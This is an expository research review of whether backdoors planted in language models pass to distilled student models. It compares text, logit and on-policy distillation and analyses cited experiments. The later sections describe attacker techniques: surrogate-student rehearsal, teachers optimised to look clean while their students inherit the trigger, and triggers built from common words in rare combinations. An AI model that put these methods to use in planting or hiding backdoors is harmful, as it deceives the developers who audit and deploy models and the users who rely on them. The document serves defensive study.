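# Do students inherit a backdoor? Transfer of planted triggers through language model distillation

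## Backdoors, distillation and what a student model could inherit

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to make a small model that does much of what a large one does but costs less to run. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, list the makers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 among those who have used it this way. The teacher is often a model that somebody else trained and put on a public platform. If it has a backdoor, a developer who distils from it needs to know whether the student will learn the backdoor along with the teacher's skills.

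### A harmless backdoor

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) built a harmless backdoor by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The example answers were in French when the prompt gave a female name and in English when it gave a male name or no name. On average, three models trained this way answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names from the training set and on 0.0% of prompts with a male name or no name. The rate was almost as high (95.1%) for female names that were not in the training set, so the models had learned a rule about a kind of name rather than memorised a list.

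The female name is the trigger and the French answer is the planted behaviour. Prompts that contain a female name are called triggered, and all others are called clean. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) say a successful backdoor should be effective, meaning that the behaviour appears when the trigger does, and stealthy, meaning that the model otherwise behaves normally.

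Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the example of a model that answers simple factual questions. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima, but if a certain short phrase comes before the question, it agrees with the user. On clean prompts it gets about 88% of answers right, roughly what it would score with no backdoor, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find it through ordinary testing.

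### How a model chooses the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y_n = i \mid y_{<n}, x) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<n}$ is the tokens generated so far, $y_n$ is the next token, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $M$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A higher temperature $\gamma$ spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and a lower one concentrates it on the most likely tokens. The software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

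Some invented numbers show why this matters for backdoors. Suppose a user who gives no name asks for the capital of Peru. An ordinary model starts its answer with "The" with probability 0.9 and with the French "La" with probability 0.00001. The backdoored model has the same probability for "The", but its probability for "La" is 0.0001. This tenfold difference is obvious from the probabilities, but someone who saw only the models' answers would not notice it in thousands of tries. Only experiments can show whether real backdoors change the probabilities on clean prompts in this way.

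Early work on distillation gives some reason to think that a student might inherit a backdoor. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, noted that the tiny probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers contain a lot of information. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse, and a student can learn from these probabilities which digits each 2 resembles. In one experiment, they distilled a digit classifier using data with every 3 removed. After they corrected a single bias value, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had never seen one in training. So a student can learn how its teacher treats inputs that are missing from the distillation data, which a backdoor would require to transfer through clean prompts. The analogy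 is loose, because a 3 shares strokes with other digits, whereas a rare trigger word may share very little with an ordinary prompt.

### Text, logit and on-policy distillation

In text distillation the developer collects prompts, lets the teacher answer them, and trains the student on the answers as if a person had written them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method for machine translation, under the name that many papers still use. They trained the student on the highest-scoring translation that a search through the teacher's outputs could find. With chat models, developers usually draw a sample instead. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the cross-entropy on the teacher's tokens:

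$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} \log p_S^{\theta}(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts, $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution, $p_S^{\theta}$ is the student's, and $\theta$ is the student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $y$ is an answer from the teacher, $L_y$ is its length in tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers. The loss is small when the student assigns high probability to each token in the teacher's answer. Computing it requires only the teacher's text, so text distillation is the standard method with closed commercial models, as *SODA* (2026) notes.

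Logit distillation uses the teacher's whole distribution at each position. Most papers on backdoors mean this method when they write "knowledge distillation". It measures the gap between teacher and student with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and averages it over the positions in the text:

$$L_{\text{logit}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y}\sum_{v \in V} p_T(v \mid y_{<n}, x)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid y_{<n}, x)}{p_S^{\theta}(v \mid y_{<n}, x)}\right]$$

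$V$ is the vocabulary, and $v$ runs over every token in it. The text $y$ may come from the teacher or from a person. The inner sum is the KL divergence at one position, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree exactly. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085 with natural logarithms, so the student learns from all three of the teacher's probabilities. Under text distillation, the student would train on a single token sampled from the teacher, probably the first. The loss would then be −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and that sample would give no information about how the teacher ranked the other two tokens.

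The two losses are closely related. Cross-entropy against the teacher's full distribution differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student, so minimising one minimises the other. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. With unlimited samples of the teacher's answers, a text student would therefore receive the same information as a logit student trained on the same prompts. In practice samples are limited, and a token with a probability of one in ten thousand appears about once in ten thousand draws from the same position, while logit distillation gives the student that probability every time.

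Logit distillation requires more access to the teacher. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which open-weight models provide and closed services mostly do not, and the two models' vocabularies must match or at least overlap. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used a Gemma teacher with a slightly larger vocabulary than its student's and compared the two models only over the tokens they shared. Their loss also included cross-entropy on the teacher's text alongside the KL term. This is common, so real training runs often combine text and logit distillation.

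Both methods have a weakness unrelated to security. The student trains on text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own answers. The student answers a prompt, the teacher computes its probabilities at each position of the answer, and training moves the student towards them. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) developed a general form of the method that allows several measures of divergence. Thinking Machines, an AI company, uses the reverse KL divergence, which swaps student and teacher in the formula and averages over tokens the student produced. The company compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves.

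The difference could be large for a backdoor, because the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. In the Thinking Machines version, the teacher supplies only its probability for the token the student generated, so the high probability it gives "La" would not be recorded until the student happened to generate "La" itself.

### Why a student differs from a copy

Hinton and colleagues argued against identifying a network's knowledge with its parameter values, and described it as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. Copying the weights copies the entire mapping, including the parts nobody has examined, whereas distillation reproduces only what the student can infer from the teacher's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. For backdoors, it is therefore misleading to describe a distilled model as a smaller copy of its teacher, as people sometimes do.

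A developer who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it thus starts with the backdoor in place, and further training may not remove it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) trained backdoored AI agents on thousands of clean examples, and attack success stayed above 90% on one benchmark of agent tasks and at 100% on another. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) was less persistent. It made a model leak its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length, and it still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted articles as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean model (91.55% against 91.68%), so an ordinary performance check would have missed the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed a broader set of cases and found outcomes ranging from complete erasure to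 full persistence, so backdoors often survive fine-tuning, but not always.

The student, by contrast, starts without a backdoor unless its starting model has one of its own. Its weights come from a different model, or from the teacher's base model before anyone planted the backdoor, so it has to learn the teacher's backdoor from the training signal. In the French example, the student must learn both the behaviour and the arbitrary condition that triggers it, and a distillation set without female names contains examples of neither.

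### Attack success rate and false trigger rate

A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which it produces the planted behaviour. The more effective the backdoor, the higher this rate. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which the model produces the same behaviour, and it is low when the backdoor is stealthy.

A student's success rate means little without its false trigger rate, which is how often it shows the backdoor behavior on clean prompts. Suppose a tester sends 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts to a student whose teacher had the French backdoor. The student answers in French on 120 of the triggered prompts, a success rate of 60%, and on 90 of the clean ones, a false trigger rate of 45%. Three quarters of the apparent successes would then probably have happened without the trigger. The trigger accounts for the other 15 percentage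 points, with a margin of error of about 10 at this sample size. With 50 prompts of each kind, the tester could not have told the effect from zero. If the false trigger rate were 2% instead, the trigger would account for 58 points.

Both patterns occur in real students. When De Muri and colleagues distilled a Qwen teacher with a backdoor for harmful answers, the student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of triggered prompts and 45.3% of clean ones, although the teacher had done so for only 4.3% of clean prompts. In a separate test with Llama 2 models, where the planted behaviour was again a reply in French, the student replied in French to 62.8% of triggered prompts and 1.9% of clean ones. These two students would look almost the same in a table that listed only success rates on triggered prompts.

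Even a high false trigger rate needs to be compared with a baseline, because distillation itself removes some safety training. In De Muri and colleagues' main experiments on harmful answers, students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, and about 20% when the distillation data consisted of mathematics problems. Measuring this loss requires a student with a clean teacher.

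The measured success rate also depends on what counts as the behaviour, and refusals are harder to recognise than French. Mansurov and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the teacher refuse with one fixed sentence, and at first they counted only responses that contained this sentence word for word. Every student scored 0.0%. They then had a language model judge whether each response was a refusal of any kind, and found that some students refused up to 85.5% of triggered prompts in their own words. The judge agreed with human raters on 98% of a sample of 50 responses. A success rate of zero under exact matching is therefore weak evidence that a student did not inherit the backdoor.

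### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a teacher has a high attack success rate and a low false trigger rate, and a student begins without the backdoor. After distillation, how do the student's two rates compare with those of the same student distilled from a clean teacher? The student may have inherited the behaviour with its trigger, the behaviour without the trigger, or neither.

| Outcome | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Student with this pattern |
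|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with its trigger | 62.8% | 1.9% | Llama 2, French answers (De Muri and colleagues) |
| Behaviour without the trigger | 20.7% | 21.1% | Mistral, harmful answers (De Muri and colleagues) |
| Neither | 0.0% | 0.0% | Qwen3-0.6B, refusals, text distillation (Mansurov and colleagues) |

The middle row is the hardest to interpret. The Mistral student's Llama 2 teacher was almost always harmless on clean prompts, but the student gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time with or without the trigger. It may have learned the harmful behaviour but not the trigger condition, or its safety training may have worn off. The harm to users is much the same either way, though ordinary testing can reveal it. Other students fall between the rows, such as the Qwen student at 63.3% and 45.3%. Testing on clean prompts cannot identify a student that reacts to any odd string of characters,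 so Sumit and colleagues also measure selectivity, which is how often the exact trigger works minus how often similar harmless strings do.

A backdoor could reach a student by five routes. First, the teacher's text on clean prompts might carry traces of it. Second, the teacher's token probabilities on those prompts might carry more, particularly if an attacker chose the trigger with distillation in mind. Third, the distillation data might include triggered prompts, so the student would see the trigger and behaviour together and might learn the link with little help from the teacher's probabilities. Fourth, in on-policy distillation, the backdoor could pass only through the teacher's scores on the student's own writing. Fifth, it could pass through subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers.

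## What text and token probabilities carry when the trigger never appears

A developer who distils from a backdoored teacher will usually send it only clean prompts, and a well-hidden backdoor barely changes the teacher's answers to them. Any part of the backdoor that passes to the student must then come from small differences in the text of those answers or in their token probabilities.

### How often planted content appears in ordinary answers

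In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much planted content ends up in synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. They used five published methods to put backdoors into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three planted behaviours: harmful answers, negative sentiment and refusals. Each of the 15 resulting models then answered clean queries from public training datasets. The infection rate, the share of answers containing the planted content, ranged from 0.00% to 0.45%. Yet 13 of the 15 models produced the planted behaviour on more than 84% of triggered prompts.

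The paper also tested poisoning that ties the planted content to a topic instead of a trigger word. One model, for example, learned to praise a particular politician whenever he came up. The infection rate reached 1.10% in one case and stayed at or below 0.22% in the others. The paper's text puts infection rates below 0.1%, which is lower than several values in its tables, but planted content is rare by either set of figures.

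The paper attributes the low infection rate to how few queries concern the poisoned topics. Of about 4.3 million queries from three public datasets (one of general instructions, one for safety training and one for reasoning), between 0.00% and 0.24% were related to a poisoned topic, depending on the topic and the dataset. Because the developer chooses the queries, an attacker gains little by poisoning the teacher more heavily. The paper also presents an attack that makes a poisoned model insert the planted content into answers to unrelated queries. This raises the infection rate to well over half in many settings, but it also puts the content where a reader of the data could find it.

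Even the worst of the 15 backdoored models would contribute only 13 or 14 affected answers to a set of 3,000. A student would also learn nothing about the trigger from those answers, because they pair the planted behaviour, refusal, with ordinary questions. Learning from them would make the student slightly more likely to refuse such questions.

### Biases that show in ordinary answers

By contrast, a student can learn a planted behaviour when it appears on prompts that the developer uses. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, taught a Gemma 2 teacher with 9 billion parameters to advertise a fictitious company. In one version, they wanted the advertisements to appear only in summaries of product reviews, and they poisoned 25 of the 10,000 training examples. The teacher then advertised the company in 69.4%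 of its review summaries, and a 2-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's text did so in 76.9% of its own. Neither model advertised in any of its answers to other tasks.

In another version, 50 poisoned examples covered many tasks. On the tasks used for distillation, 69.2% of the teacher's answers and 73.6% of the student's then contained advertising. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the rates were 5.6% for the teacher and 33.4% for the student.

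Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. The first pair of figures is weak evidence on its own, because the teacher's rate varied by about 10 points over three runs and the student's by about 7. But the student also scored higher than its teacher with other pairs of models and with five other biases, including phishing links and insecure code. The rise on unseen tasks is also far too large to be noise. A likely reason is that the student's training data contained many more advertisements. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples were poisoned, whereas about 70% of the answers it wrote for the student contained an advertisement.

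The teacher's probabilities added little because the text already showed the bias. For review summaries, logit distillation raised the student's rate by 4.2 points over text distillation. In the many-task version, it raised the rate by 1.8 points on the distillation tasks and lowered it by 3.8 points on unseen ones. The bias also passed between the Qwen and Gemma model families in both directions, as one would expect if the student was learning it from the text.

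The review-summary version is conditional, much like a backdoor, but a type of task activates it instead of a trigger word. The student learned both the behaviour and its condition. So a conditional behaviour can pass through text, provided the distillation prompts meet the condition. A developer who wants a model that summarises reviews will ask for review summaries, but will almost never type a secret trigger by chance.

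### What probabilities can show that samples miss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planted refusal always opens with the same token. On a clean prompt, the backdoored teacher gives that token a 0.1% probability of starting the answer, and a clean model gives it 0.001%. A developer who samples 3,000 answers from the backdoored teacher will see the token about 3 times on average. About one developer in 20 will not see it, and the others will find a few odd refusals among thousands of good answers, which is normal for a language model.

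Logit distillation gives the student the 0.1% itself, on every prompt. If all the other tokens are lumped together, the KL divergence between the backdoored teacher and the clean model at that position is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.00001} + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99999} \approx 0.0046 - 0.0010 = 0.0036 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. This is a very small gap, but it is there in each of the 3,000 examples.

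Sampled text contains as much information on average as token probabilities, consistent with the close relation between the two losses. Each refusal adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence that the teacher differs from a clean model, and each ordinary answer subtracts about 0.001 nats. Over 3,000 examples, the expected total is about 11 nats with either method. With text, however, nearly all of that evidence comes from three refusals, which may be unrepresentative.

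This matters a good deal for a backdoor, because the student has to learn what the refusals depend on as well as that they happen. Suppose the teacher's probability of refusing is actually 0.15% on the half of the prompts that resemble a triggered prompt in some respect, and 0.05% on the other half. Of three sampled refusals, about two should come from the first half and one from the second, a split that could easily be chance. The teacher's probabilities show the threefold difference directly, because each prompt comes with its own value of 0.15% or 0.05%.

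The arithmetic cannot show that a pattern this faint will make a student refuse outright when the trigger finally appears. But as with the handwritten 3s, probabilities on one set of inputs can teach a student about others, even when the teacher has memorised its answers. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained teacher networks until they fitted a fixed set of inputs and labels perfectly, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for only part of the set. The students also learned something about the remaining pairs, which they had never seen.

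### Refusal backdoors and benchmark knowledge

Mansurov and colleagues directly compared text and logit distillation, using the refusal backdoor described earlier. Their teachers were a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma model labelled 4B. Each teacher had one student of its own size and one smaller student (0.6B for Qwen and 2B for Gemma).

The students trained on two kinds of data, with 3,000 examples of each. One was answers to general questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. The other was lists of numbers that the teacher had continued, a kind of data other researchers have used to study subliminal learning. For each kind, one set of students trained on the teacher's text and another on the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position, which makes four channels in all.

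They repeated the whole experiment with four triggers: a made-up word, two arbitrary five-digit numbers, and a combination of words that are common in the distillation data. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts.

To test whether other hidden properties transfer through the same channels, they also trained teachers on two multiple-choice science benchmarks, GPQA (graduate level) and ARC-Challenge (school level). No benchmark question appeared in any student's data. The table gives averages over the four students, and the refusal figures are also averaged over the four triggers. Benchmark gains are in percentage points over the untrained students.

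| Student's training | Refusals on triggered prompts | Refusals on clean prompts | GPQA gain | ARC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 2.19% | 0.94% | – | – |
| Text, number lists | 2.12% | 1.06% | +3.17 | +2.35 |
| Text, Dolly | 1.31% | 0.87% | +4.81 | +3.16 |
| Logits, number lists | 9.91% | 1.94% | +1.90 | +1.92 |
| Logits, Dolly | 31.03% | 3.72% | +4.81 | +2.50 |

Text distillation did not pass on the backdoor. Across both kinds of data, its students refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, slightly fewer than the base models' 2.19%. Students trained by logit distillation refused 20.47%. The larger Gemma student trained this way on Dolly with the common-word trigger had the highest rate, refusing 85.5% of triggered prompts but only 4.0% of clean ones. When distilled through text instead, the same student refused 1.5% of triggered prompts.

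The common-word trigger accounts for much of the average, but logit distillation on Dolly still produced refusal rates from 6.5% to 46.0% with the other three triggers (mean about 22%). The larger student refused more often than the smaller one in both families and for all four triggers. This may be because a larger student can imitate its teacher more closely or because it started from the same base model as the teacher, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

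Most of these results come from a single training run, so a difference of 20 points between two individual cells may mean very little. Mansurov and colleagues picked the two five-digit triggers at random, hoping that a numeric trigger would pass more easily through number lists. After logit distillation on number lists, the larger Gemma student refused 35.0% of prompts containing one number and 16.0% of those containing the other. The gap between text and logit distillation is better supported, since logit distillation on Dolly led to a higher refusal rate than text distillation on Dolly for every student and every trigger. It is unknown whether the gap would hold for much larger models, or for families other than Qwen and Gemma.

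The benchmark results are more mixed than the averages suggest. GPQA's test set has only 198 questions, so a gain of 4.81 points is between nine and ten questions, and the base models' average of 26.25% is barely better than guessing among four options. The Gemma teacher scored 89.42% on ARC before training on the benchmark and 88.57% after, so it had no gain to pass on, and its students' scores moved by less than one point either way. Mansurov and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, which is plausible for the larger student, but the smaller one began at 77.82% and had plenty of room to improve.

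The Qwen results on ARC are the most convincing. The smaller student went from 50.00% to 57.25% when it trained on the teacher's Dolly text, and to 56.31% when it trained only on the teacher's number lists. The same student distilled from a teacher without the benchmark training scored 49.23% and 47.44%, so ordinary distillation does not explain the gain. These teachers had never seen the ARC test questions, so the student must have picked up some general skill at the task. The GPQA teachers had trained on the test questions, so their students may also have learned memorised answers.

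### Why the backdoor needed probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how widely each property affects the teacher's probabilities. Benchmark training shifts them at many positions in many kinds of text, so even a sampled list of numbers contains some trace of it. A backdoor is sparse and conditional, and they write that it leaves the probabilities unchanged wherever the trigger is absent.

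The last part of this can't be quite right, because if the backdoor had left the probabilities on clean prompts untouched, logit distillation on those prompts would have had nothing to pass on. Their own measurements show that the backdoor changed behavior on clean prompts. The Qwen teachers refused between 4.0% and 5.5% of clean test prompts, while the model they came from refused about 0.5%. The Gemma teachers refused 2.0% to 2.5%, compared with 1.5% for their original model.

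They also measured the probability that each model gave to each token of the planted refusal sentence. On clean prompts, the average log-probability was −0.27 for the Qwen teachers, equivalent to a typical probability of about 76% per token, and −0.49 for the Gemma teachers, or about 61%. The end of a stock sentence is easy to predict once the beginning is in place, so these figures are less alarming than they may seem. Still, the teachers' backdoors were somewhat less well hidden than the one in the invented example.

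The paper does not report how many of the 3,000 Dolly answers were refusals. The Qwen teachers' refusal rate on clean test prompts would imply more than a hundred, but Dolly's questions are of a different kind and may have drawn far fewer. If there were more than a hundred, the text students trained on many refusals without learning to connect them with the trigger, because clean prompts alone gave them no way to learn that connection.

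Text distillation also changed the students' probabilities. On triggered prompts, the larger Qwen student's typical probability per token of the planted sentence rose from 0.7% before training to 11% after text distillation on Dolly, and to 35% after logit distillation. In the larger Gemma student, it rose from 4% to 25% and 56%, respectively. The text may have carried a trace of the planted sentence that was too weak to change what the student wrote. It is equally possible that training on any assistant's answers makes a polite refusal more probable. A student distilled from a clean teacher would settle the question, but Mansurov and colleagues ran that control only for the benchmarks.

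### Why exact matching found nothing

Exact matching gave every student a score of 0.0%, but it had worked well for the teachers. Their exact-match scores were within a percentage point of the judge model's, because a triggered teacher repeats the planted sentence almost word for word.

The students' refusals varied in wording. Some students gave a generic apology, while others claimed not to understand the question, denied having the capability, or treated a harmless request, such as one for a sales-forecasting algorithm, as forbidden. Ignoring case and punctuation did not help, because the whole sentence still had to match. Searching for a phrase like "I'm sorry" missed some refusals and flagged some answers that were not refusals.

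The result of zero is unsurprising given these probabilities. The planted sentence is roughly 20 tokens long, so a student that gives each token a probability of 56%, the highest average for any student, would write the whole sentence about once in 100,000 attempts.

Logit distillation on clean prompts also gives the student little opportunity to learn the exact wording. The student is trained on the teacher's probabilities only at positions in the training answers, most of which are ordinary. At the first position, it can learn that an apology is a little more likely than it should be. But the training data rarely includes positions after an apology has begun, where the teacher's probabilities would favor the exact words of the planted sentence. A student trained this way could well learn when to refuse but not the planted wording, and so word its refusals differently. The paper does not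 test this explanation, though it is consistent with the paraphrases.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to count only explicit refusals, not wrong, evasive or garbled answers. The students' high scores are therefore unlikely to come from poor answers to prompts that the trigger word had made ungrammatical. The base models answered the same triggered prompts without refusing, so the refusals came from the distillation.

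It is less clear that the students learned the exact trigger. In 14 of 60 refusals, across three of the triggers, the larger Qwen student gave the trigger as its reason for refusing and explained what was wrong with it. When asked for a database query with the made-up word in the middle, it replied that the word was not valid in the query language. When a question about the best countries to visit contained a five-digit number, it suggested that the year might be a typo. To a user, these would look like sensible complaints about a malformed request.

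A model that had learned to refuse any prompt containing something out of place would also naturally give these responses. Mansurov and colleagues did not insert other odd words or numbers for comparison, so their results do not show how specific the students' refusals are to the planted trigger. A student that refuses at any stray number has still picked up a fault from its teacher, but that fault is different from the one the attacker planted and much easier to find.

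### A conflicting result

A backdoor can fail to transfer even when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. Before designing their own trigger, De Muri and colleagues took six Llama 2 models with published backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They distilled each into a clean Llama 2 student on Alpaca, another public instruction dataset. On 300 harmful requests with the trigger added, the students complied between 0.7% and 5.7% of the time. For half the backdoors, students complied no more often with the trigger than without it, and the largest difference was 3 percentage points, or nine requests. Mansurov and colleagues cite this as a result about text distillation, but De Muri and colleagues matched the teacher's logits, the same method that succeeded with refusals.

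De Muri and colleagues argue that the distillation data gave the students no signal about the backdoor because the trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. The refusal experiments cast doubt on this as a general rule. Dolly's questions are very unlikely to contain Mansurov and colleagues' made-up word, yet the larger Gemma student refused 41.5% of prompts with that word and 4.0% of those without it.

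Weak backdoors in the teachers partly explain the low transfer. Five of the six Llama teachers complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, so their students had less to inherit. But the sixth teacher complied with 93.3%, and its student complied with 2.0%.

The planted behaviour may matter more. A teacher that is slightly too likely to refuse can show this in the first token of any answer. A teacher that is too likely to help with harmful requests shows little sign of it when someone asks for a recipe, because a safe model would help with that too. Harmful compliance also conflicts with the student's own safety training, whereas every chat model can already refuse. The two papers also used different models and data, and neither tested both behaviours with the same ordinary triggers.

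## Triggers designed to survive distillation

The six Llama 2 backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested were not designed to survive distillation. But an attacker who uploads a capable model to a public platform can expect people to distil it, and can choose the trigger or train the teacher so that the backdoor is more likely to carry over. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2021, first on classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list, and later on chat models.

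### Rehearsing on a substitute student

Some early work used distillation to remove backdoors. Li et al. (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tuned a backdoored image classifier on only 5% of the clean training data while making its internal attention patterns match those of a second network that had already been fine-tuned on clean data. This erased six kinds of backdoor.

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) presented an attack on image classifiers that could survive distillation. The attacker can't watch the developer's training run, so they distil the backdoored teacher into a student of their own, check whether the trigger works on it, adjust the trigger, and try again. Later papers call this practice model a shadow or surrogate student.

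Simulating the distillation in advance helps the attacker only if the simulation resembles the developer's actual process. The attacker therefore has to guess the developer's data and distillation method, and roughly what kind of model the student will be. According to De Muri and colleagues, the 2021 attack assumed that the attacker knew the student's exact training dataset.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to text classifiers, such as a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. A successful trigger makes the model label a negative review as positive. Text is harder to work with than images because an attacker can adjust pixels slightly but has to replace whole words. Cheng and colleagues began with words that appear only in examples of the target label and discarded the most obvious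 ones, such as "good". They then poisoned the teacher while distilling it into a shadow student, and used the student's responses to pick better trigger words.

The paper reports that over 80% of the backdoor's effect transferred across five tasks and several student architectures. Triggers fixed in advance did poorly. The attacker assumes that the developer will use the same kind of architecture and the same dataset, and uploads a clean dataset with the teacher to make this more likely.

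The 80% figure may overstate what the student inherited. A word that appears only in positive reviews should push almost any sentiment classifier towards "positive", including one whose teacher had no backdoor. Measuring how much of the effect comes from the word itself requires a student distilled from a clean teacher. A classifier is also an easier target than a chat model, because the trigger only has to change a choice among a few labels rather than a whole answer.

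### A backdoor that only the student shows

In these attacks the trigger works on the teacher too, so a careful audit of the teacher could in principle find it. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained teachers that behave normally even when the trigger is present, but whose students respond to it after distillation on clean data.

The method again uses a surrogate student, but the attacker now optimises the teacher as well as the trigger. In each round, the attacker simulates distillation by training the surrogate to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on clean data. The attacker then adjusts the teacher so that it gives the right label whether or not the trigger is present, while the surrogate gives the right label on clean inputs and the attacker's label on triggered ones. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation (training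 the teacher) contains another (training the student).

Chen and colleagues report attack success below 2.2% in the teacher and above 52% in the student. The teacher also passed seven detection methods, four that examine a model and three that examine its inputs. This is to be expected, because these methods look for a trigger that works on the model being tested, and this one rarely works on the teacher. Even an auditor who knew the exact trigger would have seen it fail on the teacher at least 97% of the time.

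In this scenario, a platform checks the teacher, approves it and releases it to developers. The result of the check is accurate, since the teacher is safe to use as it is, but it doesn't show that models distilled from the teacher are safe. To detect this kind of attack, an auditor would have to distil the teacher and test the resulting student, much as the attacker did.

It is unclear how general the attack is. Chen and colleagues worked with classifiers, and they made the problem tractable by first finding a trigger pattern that naturally survives distillation, then training the teacher to ignore it. Such a pattern may exploit a weakness that students of clean teachers share. If so, the attacker has planted less in the student than the 52% suggests, though the trigger can still fool the developer's model.

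### Distillation data that brings out the backdoor

A backdoor can also reach a student without any rehearsal if the distillation data happens to activate it. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied developers who have a teacher but not its training data, perhaps because privacy law protects it, and who use artificial inputs instead. Hong and colleagues put ten published backdoors into image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and distilled each in four ways.

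None of the ten backdoors transferred when distillation used 10,000 clean images of the usual kind. The other three methods used artificial or unrelated images, and with each of them, three to eight of the backdoors transferred to the student with more than 90% attack success.

Two of the three methods synthesise images with the teacher's help, and a common way to do this is to search for inputs on which teacher and student disagree most:

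$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

Here $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for image $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. The search looks for images where the two models' outputs differ because training on those images should improve the student most. But if the student lacks the backdoor, its outputs also differ sharply from the teacher's on triggered images, so the search can add images containing something like the trigger to the training data.

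The third method rules this out as the only explanation. It trains the student on patches cut from a single unrelated picture, which the teacher did not help produce, and backdoors still transferred. Hong and colleagues conclude that a student can acquire a backdoor without seeing the trigger if it learns from the poisoned teacher's probabilities on certain kinds of input. The backdoor apparently had little effect on those probabilities for ordinary photographs, but a larger effect for odd patches.

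This suggests that an attacker could choose a trigger that ordinary data will partly activate, instead of hoping for unusual data.

### Common words in a rare combination

An attacker who wants a backdoor to pass from teacher to student needs a trigger rare enough that the teacher's users won't type it by accident and discover the backdoor, but common enough that the distillation data shows how the teacher reacts to it. De Muri and colleagues reconciled these aims with a trigger made of several ordinary words that often appear separately but seldom together.

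The trigger words were chosen by examining public datasets that developers often use for distillation. The trigger for Alpaca has three words, each of which appears in about 3,800 to 5,400 of the dataset's 52,000 examples. All three appear together in only 128. The words can be anywhere in the prompt and need not be adjacent.

One of the six older backdoors also required several words to trigger it, but its designers had avoided common words. Its student complied with 3.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 4.3% of those without it, so the trigger had no effect.

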